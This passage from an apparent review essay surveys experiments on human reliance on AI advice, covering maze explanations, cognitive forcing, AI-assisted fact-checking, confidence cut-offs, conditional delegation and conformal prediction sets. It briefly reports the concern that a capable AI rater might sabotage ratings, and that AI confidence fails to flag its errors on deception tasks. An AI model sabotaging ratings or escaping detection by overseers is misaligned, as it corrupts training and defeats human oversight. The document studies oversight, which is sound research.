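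*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) provides a better test because it varied the effort of solving and the effort of checking separately. The 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. In pilot studies, people without help were right 83.5% of the time. The researchers set the simulated AI's accuracy at 80%, so copying it could not raise accuracy much.

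In the first experiment, some people saw only the AI's chosen exit, and others also saw its path highlighted. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall. The highlighted path reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy on the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), but it did not reduce over-reliance on small or medium ones. On a small maze, people can find the exit about as easily as they can check a path, so the explanation saves them little work.

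The second experiment replaced the highlighted path with written directions such as "left, up, right, up". These contained the same information but took more effort to follow on the maze, and people who saw them over-relied on the AI no less than people who saw no explanation. In a third experiment, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer. In a fourth, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

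Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice about effort, since people check when checking is easy enough and being right is worth the trouble. On this view, most earlier explanations failed because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. This fits the study by Bansal and colleagues, in which people could judge a review in about 17 seconds. It may also fit Cohen and colleagues' results, because readers can compare a written argument directly with a written question but have to translate a written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes.

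The maze experiments were a favorable test of explanations, however, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. In real tasks, the explanation for a wrong answer may have no visible flaw. A film review can contain glowing phrases and still be negative overall, and a language model can give a sensible argument for a false conclusion. A flawed explanation also doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. In a maze, the path shown may be broken while another path leads to the same exit.

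Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found that even mathematical working may not help people judge a model's answers. They asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether a model's answers to competition problems were correct. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the working. The sample was small, and these students had little room to improve. Using other language models as judges, they also found that the working of more accurate models was no easier to check, and often harder, mainly when the answer was wrong. Training models to produce responses that people prefer seemed to make this worse, perhaps by making bad arguments sound better. If so, people may find it harder to catch the remaining errors as models improve.

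Some features make errors easier to notice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but over-reliance was lower when there were citations to sources or visible inconsistencies. A designer could also show the evidence without recommending an answer, since *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) links missed errors to explanations that recommend one.

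### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can change when people see explanations instead of making the explanations easier to check. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the AI's answer appeared from the start, which made independent judgement difficult. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried three ways of making people think first, which they call cognitive forcing. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar one that had fewer. Some had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation, and could then change their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third group had to click a button to see it.

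Together, these designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation at once, but did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs mainly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking.

However, less over-reliance doesn't mean better judgement. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that the forcing designs also made people follow correct suggestions less often. A design that makes people ignore the AI more, whether it is right or wrong, gives them more influence over the outcome but doesn't help them choose which suggestions to follow. In the simple model, it moves them back towards deciding alone.

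Committing to an answer can also make people stubborn. Berger and colleagues examined cases in which the first person and the AI disagreed and the AI was right. People who received the AI's advice did not adopt it often enough, and a second person who didn't know an AI was involved sided with its answer more often. People's confidence in their first answers may explain this. When students' first answers to Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles differed from the AI's, the least confident students switched to its answer 81.8% of the time and the most confident 35.9%. Switching less when confident is sensible only if people's confidence is a good guide to whether they are right.

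Giving people only part of the explanation is another way to make them think. De Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* with 264 people who looked for the shortest route through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, although the effect on performance varied with task difficulty and how much people enjoyed thinking. People can check the answer in both tasks, so they have something definite to work out when part of the explanation is missing.

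Deciding before seeing the AI's advice does not guarantee a more independent final decision. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five specialists formed their own hypotheses before using a diagnostic AI, while three specialists and three trainees used it throughout. Both groups improved by similar amounts, but the group that formed hypotheses first agreed with the AI more in the end. The groups were small and only one included trainees, so this difference may reflect who the doctors were more than when they saw the advice.

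## Checking facts in AI output: evidence without a verdict

Cognitive forcing delays the machine's answer, but people still see it. A designer can instead withhold the answer and show only the sources the machine found, and can also give people only the cases where the machine is unsure. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested both ideas at Google DeepMind by asking people to judge whether sentences written by a chatbot were accurate.

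Such judgements matter because companies train language models partly on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training adjusts the model to produce answers they would rate highly. If raters miss a false statement that sounds right, the training rewards it. AI can rate far more answers than people can, often more accurately. But Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, warn that an AI rater may share blind spots with the model it rates. Jain and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might sabotage the rating. They use "amplified oversight" for methods that use AI to help people supervise AI, including AI that outperforms experts.

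### The AI rater and its confidence

The 1,918 test sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained people labelled each sentence, and their majority answer counted as correct. The correct labels are therefore human judgments, unlike those for the hotel reviews.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, and picked out word-for-word quotations. It then explained what the quotations showed about each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence.

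To measure confidence, the researchers ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence. They discarded runs that failed an automatic format check, which left about 33 on average, and used the most common verdict as the label.

confidence = runs that gave the most common verdict ÷ all valid runs

If 20 of 33 valid runs gave "accurate" and 13 gave "inaccurate", the label would be "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. With two possible verdicts, confidence can't fall below 0.5. The AI was right more often on these sentences when its confidence was higher, but high confidence doesn't guarantee a correct label, since a model can make the same mistake in all 33 runs.

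### Dividing the cases

The AI rater's labels were 87.7% accurate. The researchers also recruited 475 people online, who could search the web but had no help from the AI. Individually, they were right 75.1% of the time. The majority vote of the five or six people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time, still well below the AI.

People did better than the AI on the sentences where its runs disagreed most, so the researchers kept the AI's label when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the people's majority vote for the rest. This left 280 sentences to people. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time.

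combined accuracy = AI's accuracy on all cases + share given to people × (people's accuracy on that share − AI's accuracy on it)

= 0.877 + (280 ÷ 1,918) × (0.713 − 0.605) ≈ 0.893

The combination was 89.3% accurate, better than either people or the AI alone. It got about 30 more sentences right than the AI did.

The gain depended on which sentences people received. If they had judged 280 sentences chosen at random, accuracy would have fallen to about 86.7%, as the simple model of handing over decisions predicts when people hand over 85% of cases. Dividing the cases by confidence put accuracy 2.6 points above that prediction.

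In a later round, 264 raters saw the search results and quotations that the AI found, but not its reasoning or verdict. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and combined accuracy rose to 91.3%.

These figures may slightly overstate performance, because the researchers chose 0.62 after seeing which cut-offs worked best on the same sentences. A range of other cut-offs below 0.74 also gave better results than the AI alone.

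### Control over 15% of the decisions

In this arrangement, people's votes settled the label for about 15% of the sentences, with no AI verdict to sway them. Even knowing that the AI was unsure would hardly influence them, because low confidence, unlike a place in Tripadvisor's moderation queue, gives little hint of which verdict is right.

People had no influence on the other 85% of sentences. The AI was right on about 92% of those 1,638 sentences, leaving about 125 errors that nobody had a chance to catch. Even perfect raters could have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%. When raters had the quotations, about three-quarters of the remaining errors were in sentences they never saw.

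People also changed few labels overall. Individual raters working without help agreed with the AI on about 58% of the 280 sentences. At that rate, their answers would replace the AI's label on about 117 sentences, or 6% of all sentences. Each rater had even less influence, because a majority had to decide.

Whoever sets the cut-off has more control than any rater. Raising it from 0.62 to 0.75 would send 611 sentences, almost a third of the total, to people without changing how anyone judges a sentence. This division of labour may be acceptable for training data, since little depends on any one sentence. It would be harder to defend if each case concerned a person with a right to a human decision.

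### Which parts of the AI's work help

Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of about 72 people to find out what raters should see. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives results for the 280 low-confidence sentences, with percentages where the paper states them. "Better" and "worse" mean a significant difference from the group with no help.

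| Help | When the AI's label was right | When the AI's label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3%, better | 64.0%, no significant change |
| Verdict | Better | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86%, better | Worse |
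| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84%, better | Worse |
| Two opposed arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. About five of those six percentage points came from sentences the AI had labeled correctly, though these raters never saw its labels.

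People who also saw the reasoning and verdict were right 69.8% of the time overall. They were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, so they must have been right only about 45% of the time when it was wrong. This means they agreed with 86% of the AI's right labels and about 55% of its wrong ones, a difference of 31 points. The difference was 33 points for people without help and 43 for those who saw only search results and quotations. The quotations made people better at telling true sentences from false ones. Adding the reasoning and verdict moved their answers towards the AI's label whether it was right or wrong.

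This fits Fok and Weld's argument that help improves decisions when people can use it to check the answer. Search results alone did not help, perhaps because people still had to find the relevant passage themselves. People were slowest with search results, and every kind of help made them slower than having none.

Withholding the verdict doesn't entirely remove the AI's influence, because the quotations came from a run that had reached the AI's majority verdict and could have favoured that verdict. If they did, the effect was too small to lower accuracy when the AI was wrong.

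The evidence that quotations improve accuracy is much weaker than the evidence that reasoning with a wrong verdict reduces it (p < 0.001). The researchers compared nine kinds of help with none, and the result for quotations (p = 0.023) would not be significant after a standard correction for that many comparisons. People who saw only quotations were also not significantly more accurate than those who saw quotations, reasoning and a verdict.

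Offering people more pay did not solve the problem. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Higher rewards had reduced over-reliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes, where every error was visible.

The two opposed arguments came from runs of the AI that had reached different verdicts. People shown them were right 64.9% of the time, slightly but not significantly less often than people without help. The researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides. The arguments were also twice as long in total as the next longest kind of help, and many people may have ignored them.

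### Evidence in other fact-checking experiments

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found a similar contrast with deliberately tricky claims about topics covered on Wikipedia. Groups of 16 people saw the claims alone, with ten retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs, or with an explanation from ChatGPT that included its verdict. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims.

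| Help | Accuracy | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

People were almost equally accurate overall with the paragraphs and with the explanation, but those who saw the explanation were wrong about two-thirds of the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. Showing arguments for and against the claim reduced over-reliance, but it didn't make people more accurate than the paragraphs alone did, and neither did adding the explanation to the paragraphs.

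People took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half minutes with the paragraphs. A moderator with a long queue might reasonably prefer the explanation, especially if management measures only average accuracy.

People may still read the evidence when they also have a verdict. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdict on eight claims, a figure for how certain the AI was, and two documents they could open on the same screen. Two groups also saw a written explanation, either of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. People said they used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information.

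Written explanations reduced how often participants opened all the evidence documents, from 83% of the time to between 55% and 57%. But the explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted the AI's verdicts. Overall, participants accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Because everyone could open the documents, the experiment can't show how much the evidence helped them tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

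In an early trial of the experiment, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true, and people often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study reliance on the AI, so they changed the question to whether to use its prediction or do more research, and added a time limit. The trial was small, but it suggests that the wording of the question can determine whether people judge the claim or the AI.

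Evidence can mislead people too. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

### Raters with more practice

Jain and colleagues later repeated their experiment with raters from the same pool, who had by then done more fact-checking. Without help, individual raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, they were right on 74.1%, compared with 67.3% in the earlier comparison of different kinds of help.

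Quotations no longer made a significant difference to accuracy. The AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). When the researchers again combined majority votes with the AI's high-confidence labels, the result was 90.3% accurate when raters had no help, 90.5% when they had quotations and 88.9% when they had the full output.

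These raters faced hardly any tradeoff between accuracy and control on the sentences they judged, because working without help was about as accurate as any alternative and preserved the most independence. The researchers call complementary performance a "moving target" because help that suits beginners can become useless or harmful as they improve.

The later results also make it unclear how much of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3% came from the quotations. People from previous rounds could take part in the round that produced the higher figure, so some raters in that round had already practised. When both groups had practice, quotations added only 0.2 percentage points. Practice may not explain all of the improvement either, since less able raters could have dropped out.

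Practice with an AI does not always make people better at judging facts on their own. In a month-long study by Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, 67 people judged whether news headlines and images were real. A chatbot then presented evidence and tried to persuade anyone who was wrong. Accuracy rose by 21% during these sessions, but by week four people's unassisted accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start. Everyone used the chatbot, so the study can't show whether people would have declined without it. The chatbot also corrected people's mistakes, whereas a fact-checker who sees only quotations has to practise reaching a verdict.

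### When confidence is a poor guide

Dividing cases by confidence works only if people are right where the machine is wrong and the machine's confidence helps to identify those cases. In a follow-up that Jain also led, Xu and colleagues found that neither condition held well on 1,586 harder and more varied questions about science, long texts, factual claims and deception. They set the confidence cut-offs on one part of the data and tested them on the rest, which the DeepMind study did not do.

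OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test items, and the majority vote of the human participants was right on 49.9%. The best combination of the two reached 69.3%, or about four more correct answers out of 952 than the AI alone. The AI determined the answer on 93% to 99% of the items, depending on the method. The participants were not experts, and specialists might have contributed more on the science questions.

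People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. Assigning each item perfectly to either a person or the AI could therefore have raised accuracy to about 78%, but the AI's confidence was often just as high when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception tasks, its confidence did not predict whether its answer was right. This is a serious weakness for oversight, because deception is one of the things overseers most need to catch. In one set of these tasks, people noticed social manipulation while the AI detected technical threats, but the confidence scores did not show which to rely on.

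Xu and colleagues also had the AI break questions into parts and give people the parts it was least sure of. This helped with some reading and search tasks but not with deception. For instance, when a conversation was about gardening, the AI wrote questions about gardening but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. People could freely answer every question they were given but had no say on that main question.

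### Letting people write the rules

Content moderators face a similar problem when a model works badly on their site. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* describes how the research team once used a model to report toxic comments on a Reddit forum. The moderators asked the team to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments. A stricter confidence cut-off might not have fixed this, since even a cut-off of 0.93 left about two false reports for every three correct ones on a collection of Reddit comments.

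In their alternative, conditional delegation, a person writes rules that each name a word. The model may report a comment only if the comment contains one of these words and the model labels it toxic.

The researchers tested this with 240 crowdworkers, using comments from Wikipedia, on which they had trained the model, and from Reddit, on which they had not. Participants searched for a word, looked at the comments containing it and the model's labels for them, and decided whether to add a rule. A comparison group wrote ordinary keyword rules that report every comment containing the word, as many Reddit moderators already do. The main measure was precision:

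precision = reported comments that are toxic ÷ all reported comments

On both sites, the model was more precise when people's rules limited where it could act than when it worked alone. The combination also beat ordinary keyword rules on Wikipedia, and so achieved complementary performance, but not on Reddit, because the model's labels were too unreliable there.

The combination can work even for a word as common as "you". On Wikipedia, the model was good at telling insults from harmless uses of the word, so a person could sensibly let it act on comments containing "you". An ordinary rule that reported every such comment would make no sense, because it would report the harmless ones too.

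Explanations helped people write rules faster but did not improve the rules. One group saw a list of the words that the model relied on most. On Reddit, their combined rules were less precise than both ordinary keyword rules and the combined rules of people who saw only the model's labels. The list seems to have primed people to choose common swear words, which Reddit users also use in friendly comments.

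In conditional delegation, people use keyword rules to choose which kinds of comment the model handles. With a confidence cut-off, they choose a number, and the model's output determines which comments fall on each side. A colleague can also read a keyword rule and object to it. The researchers call choosing the rules "proactive" agency because people do it before the model acts. But people give up control over individual comments, and a badly chosen rule can affect thousands of them.

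The experiment measured only part of what a moderator would care about, because precision does not count toxic comments that the rules miss. The participants were not moderators, did not know the communities whose comments they were judging, and wrote only about ten to twelve rules each. They also did not have to revise their rules after seeing the consequences, as moderators do when the model or the slang on their site changes.

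## Limiting which answers the person may choose

A designer can have a model limit which answers a person may choose by making the person pick from a prediction set. This is the reverse of moderators writing rules to limit what a model may decide.

Limiting people's choices deliberately takes away some of the formal authority they kept in the earlier experiments. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) argue in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* that nobody has found a reliable way to teach people when to follow a machine. If people have to choose from the set, their accuracy no longer depends on knowing when to choose an answer outside it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compare this restriction to automated systems that prevent a pilot from taking certain actions.

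### How the machine builds the set

Conformal prediction builds prediction sets that contain the correct label at a rate the designer chooses in advance. It works with any classifier that gives each label a probability, even if those probabilities are unreliable. It needs some labeled past cases that were not used to train the classifier.

1. For each past case, take the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label and subtract it from one. The result is high when the correct label surprised the classifier.

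score = 1 − classifier's probability for the label

2. Sort these scores from smallest to largest. With n past cases and an error setting e, the threshold is the score at this position, rounded up:

position = (n + 1)(1 − e)

3. For a new case, score every possible label in the same way and keep those at or below the threshold.

Suppose that there are 120 past cases and the designer accepts that 10% of sets will miss the correct label. The position is 121 × 0.9 = 108.9, so the threshold is the 109th smallest score. If that score is 0.93, a label stays in the set when the classifier gives it a probability of at least 7%. For a blurred photograph of an animal, the result might look like this (the probabilities are invented):

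| Label | Probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | 0.52 | 0.48 | Yes |
| Dog | 0.27 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Cat | 0.12 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Elephant | 0.05 | 0.95 | No |

The person now chooses between bear, dog and cat. If the animal is an elephant, they will be wrong whatever they do.

The method works because the score of a new case's correct label is equally likely to take any of the 121 positions in the ranking, provided the case is of the same kind as the past ones. The score therefore falls within the first 109 positions with probability 109/121, or just over 90%.

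This figure is an average over many cases. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, warn that it isn't the chance that a particular set contains the correct label, although some applied papers describe it that way. The sets might nearly always contain the correct label for sharp photographs and miss it much more often for blurred ones. The guarantee can also fail if new cases differ from past ones.

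Hullman and colleagues also object that a prediction set doesn't show which of its labels is most likely. A doctor looking at a photograph of a patient's skin would want to know how likely the dangerous condition in the set is. But the omission has an advantage for human agency because, although the set strongly steers the person away from the labels it leaves out, it doesn't favour any of the labels that remain.

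### Tight and loose settings

Under forced choice, a person can be right only if the set contains the correct label. Leaving aside empty sets, this means that

accuracy = share of sets with the correct label × accuracy on those sets

The error setting affects both how often the set contains the correct label and how often people choose correctly when it does. If the classifier alone is right 84.8% of the time, then at a setting of 10%, people would match it by choosing correctly from 94.2% of the sets that contain the correct label. At 5%, they would need only 89.3%, but the threshold would rise to the 115th smallest of the 120 scores, and the larger sets would make each choice harder. At 1%, the threshold is the largest score, and the set may rule out so few labels that people get almost no help.

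Higher settings shrink the sets of labels people may choose from. Many sets then hold a single label, so the classifier has in effect decided the case. At still higher settings, even the classifier's top-ranked label can miss the threshold, leaving the set empty. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez let people choose from all the labels when this happens, so an extremely strict threshold removes the restriction.

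The best setting depends on how good people are at choosing from sets of different sizes. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez designed a search that finds it by testing settings on people. They assumed that someone who picks the correct label from a large set would also have picked it from any smaller set that contained it. Under this assumption, each answer gives information about at least half of the remaining settings. Nobody can check the assumption for an individual, because a person can judge a photograph for the first time only once. On average, though, people in the study were more accurate with smaller sets that contained the correct label, except when the photographs were easy.

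### Forced choice against free choice

The study used 1,200 photographs distorted with visual noise. Each belonged to one of 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle or oven. The 2,751 participants, recruited online, gave 194,407 answers. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier 84.8%.

In the strict version, participants could choose only from the prediction set. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and pick any label outside the set. The researchers collected answers for every set that the classifier could produce from its 120 past cases, so they could compare the two versions at every setting.

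People were more accurate with the strict version across the whole range of settings that worked well. The "Other" option lets people answer correctly when the set lacks the correct label, but it also lets them wrongly leave a set that contains it. At a setting of 10%, about 100 of every 1,000 photographs would have sets without the correct label. If people with the "Other" option got 40 of those right, they would lose the entire gain by wrongly leaving the set on 40 of the other 900, or fewer than one in 22.

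Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the result with two counts from the lenient version. People found a correct label outside the set less often than they gave a wrong answer when the correct label was in it. The second count is too broad because it includes people who chose a wrong label from the set, which they could also do in the strict version. But the overall result supports the same explanation. In the strict version, people get every photograph wrong when a non-empty set omits the correct label, so that version can be more accurate only if people do better with it when the set contains the correct label. The option to choose outside the set must therefore have led people to miss correct labels that were in it.

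Prediction sets can still be useful as advice. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial in which people could always choose any label. The tasks were recognising objects in awkward photographs, naming the emotion in Reddit comments, and saying what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. Some people had no help, some saw the machine's three most likely labels, and some saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of set so that they contained the correct label about equally often.

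In all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with the fixed sets of three. A conformal set grows when the classifier is unsure, so its size is a clue to how hard the case is. However, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) notes that the benefit was uneven and that accuracy fell for some groups in the data.

Cresswell and colleagues did not test forced choice, but their figures suggest how much control it would have taken from people. The sets for photographs held an average of 1.68 of the 20 possible labels. If none was empty, at least 32% of them held only one label, and under forced choice the machine would have decided those cases.

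### People who would have been right alone

Restricting which answers people may choose causes some people to answer wrongly when they would otherwise have been right. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm because it depends on a comparison with what the person would have done without the system. They write that the restriction makes complementary performance possible but inevitably does some harm.

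If a smaller set never makes the correct label harder to pick, the harm has a simple form:

counterfactual harm = share of cases in which the person is right alone and the set omits the correct label

If someone would choose the correct label 76% of the time without restrictions, and the set they must choose from omits it 10% of the time, the restriction would prevent a correct answer in 7.6% of cases, assuming the two kinds of error are unrelated. The real share is probably lower, since a photograph that fools the classifier is often hard for people too.

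A designer can estimate this harm from people's unaided answers, before anyone uses the system. To keep it below a chosen limit, the designer picks a threshold for which

(past cases harmed + 1) ÷ (past cases + 1) ≤ limit

With 120 past cases, the threshold may harm at most five of them if the limit is 5%, and none if the limit is 1%.

Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on the noisy photographs with five classifiers. The method's thresholds usually kept harm within the limit, but the settings with the highest accuracy exceeded the 1% limit. Every setting that restricted people's choices caused some harm. The guarantee depends on the assumption about smaller sets. If the assumption holds only on average, the harm could be greater, and the researchers often found a large gap between its lowest and highest possible values.

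An ordinary predicted label can also lead someone to change a right answer to a wrong one, but they are free to reject the label. A doctor who recognises a disease but isn't allowed to enter it has more reason to complain, and it would be odd to hold the doctor responsible for the mistake.

Maximising accuracy can make the restriction harsher by removing the most likely answer. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three labels whose probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%. The person is poor at recognising the first label and often picks it by mistake when one of the others is correct. Choosing from all three, they are right 49% of the time. If the machine removes the first label, they can always tell the other two apart, and their accuracy rises to 60%. This is the most accurate set, but it guarantees an error in the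 40% of cases where the first label is correct. Conformal prediction would not build this set, because it never removes a label while keeping a less likely one, but an algorithm designed only to maximise accuracy would.

*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) extends forced choice to several people per case. The method considers only people whose first answer is in the machine's set. This improved accuracy in simulations, but it removes the people who disagree with the machine before the rest choose.

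### Letting the person propose first

In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) propose another approach, in which the person first names a set of plausible labels and the machine then removes some and adds others. The machine applies one threshold to the labels the person named and another to the rest, so a label can stay in the set because the person proposed it.

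The designer sets one limit on how often the machine may remove the correct label when the person had included it, and another on how often it may fail to add the correct label when the person had missed it. With the first limit at 5%, the machine would remove the correct label, on average, at most once in every 20 cases where the person had included it.

In tests on images, medical text and numerical predictions, the joint sets could be smaller than the person's or the machine's own, or contain the correct answer more often, or both. Somebody still has to make the final choice from the set. People may also change what they propose once they learn how the machine edits it. Noorani and colleagues have a version that adjusts its thresholds as correct answers arrive. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) deals with longer exchanges, in which each of the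 machine's sets can influence the person's next proposal, so thresholds calculated beforehand from past cases no longer work.

These limits treat all errors as equally bad, which would be a poor rule in a clinic. For *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), five clinicians set penalties for different mistakes. On a scale where zero is best, the dermatologists gave routine care for a melanoma a penalty of 10 and urgent treatment for a harmless mole a 6. Specialists who set such penalties have some control over every later decision, as moderators do when they write rules for a model.

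### Sequences of decisions

Many decisions come in sequences, where each choice changes the next problem. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested forced choice in a game about containing a wildfire on a grid of 100 squares. At each step, the player chose one burning square to put out, while the fire could spread from the others. The player tried to save as much of the forest as possible.

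An AI trained on the game scored every burning square. Players could choose only squares whose scores were close enough to the highest score, and the researchers varied how close was enough. The settings ranged from allowing any burning square to allowing little besides the top-scoring one.

The 1,600 participants played 16,000 games. At the best setting, their average result was 29.65% better than unaided players' and 2.31% better than the AI's. The difference from the AI was statistically significant (p = 0.01).

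So the person's remaining choices added something, but these figures imply that the AI alone was already about 28% better than unaided people, so nearly all the improvement was available without a player. The 2.31% may also be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same games to find the best of several dozen settings. The best setting was narrow, allowing only squares that scored within about a tenth of the full range from the AI's top-scoring square, apart from a small random allowance.

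### When there are only two labels

Forced choice offers little in a task with only two labels, such as sorting hotel reviews, because the set leaves the person with either one label or both. If the threshold is 0.7, both labels stay in the set whenever the classifier's confidence is 70% or less. The design is then equivalent to sending uncertain cases to people and having the machine classify the rest.

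A designer can instead limit how far people may move the machine's estimate. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, tried this with lies about future plans. Some people described an important activity they had planned for the coming week, and others pretended that somebody else's plan was theirs. The researchers trained a classifier on 1,313 of these statements and used it to classify the rest.

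Another 586 people judged 325 of the remaining statements on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive). The slider started in the middle for one group and at the machine's estimate for the other two. One of these two groups could move it anywhere, and the other by at most 10 points. The researchers averaged about three judgements for each statement.

| Who decided | Accuracy | Lies detected | True statements recognised |
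|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 78% |
| People free to overrule the machine | 51% | 25% | 76% |
| People limited to 10 points | 67% | 60% | 74% |
| Machine alone | 69% | 76% | 60% |

When people could freely overrule the machine, accuracy fell from 69% to chance. They tended to believe what they read and moved the slider towards "truthful", especially when the statement was a lie. Their answers matched the machine's label on 46.8% of statements, compared with 47.1% for people who never saw its estimate, so they seem to have given the estimate no weight. But in the hotel-review experiment, people followed a bare label 64.4% of the time. A starting position on a slider may be easier to ignore than a sentence that states the machine's prediction.

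The 10-point limit prevented most of the damage, but people still did not improve on the machine's accuracy. They corrected 23 of its errors and changed 28 of its right answers to wrong ones. The limit worked largely by preventing people from changing the label in most cases where the machine was confident, since they could not move an estimate of 80 below the middle of the scale. They could change the label only on statements near the middle. On the 180 statements that the machine placed between 40 and 60, the limited group was right 59% of the time and the machine 62%. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers improved accuracy on uncertain cases because they could look things up, whereas these judges had only the statement.

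Kleinberg and Verschuere did not tell the judges which clues tend to indicate a lie, and they suggest that training or explanations might help. The result therefore applies most clearly to untrained people doing a task at which they have no skill.

### Professionals and real cases

The people in these forced-choice studies were online participants, although the papers often call them "experts". Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez say that studies with doctors or other specialists are needed but would be expensive. Their own study, which included no specialists, cost £7,150.

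Medical research on prediction sets has mostly tested the sets rather than the people using them. Vazquez and Facelli (2022), in *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, found 14 papers on clinical uses, most of them produced without input from practising clinicians. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared the machine's sets for cervical cells with labels from several experts. The sets reliably contained the correct label but often also included unlikely ones, and a specialist would gain little from a set that excludes only labels they had already ruled out.

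Straitouri and colleagues cite a study in which a Google tool for skin conditions gave physicians and nurses a list of possible diagnoses as advice. The clinicians improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. This is some evidence for showing clinicians a list, but not for requiring them to choose from it.

The case for forbidding answers outside the set may be weaker for specialists. Forced choice gave higher accuracy with the noisy photographs because people left the set at the wrong times and had no information that the classifier lacked. A doctor may know the patient's history or be able to order another test. If doctors left the set mainly because of such knowledge or test results, the "Other" option could raise accuracy instead of lowering it.

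## Breast cancer screening: AI support for radiologists

Radiologists who read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) have the specialist skill that participants in most of the earlier experiments lacked. Almost all the women they screen are healthy. In southwest Sweden, where the largest trial of AI support took place, radiologists working without AI found cancer in about five of every thousand women and recalled about 19 for further tests. They can miss a cancer or raise a false alarm by recalling a healthy woman.

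European programmes usually rely on double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. Two radiologists reassess difficult cases at a consensus meeting. In Germany, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the two readers work independently. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second reader can see the first reader's decision and is therefore primed to some extent even without AI.

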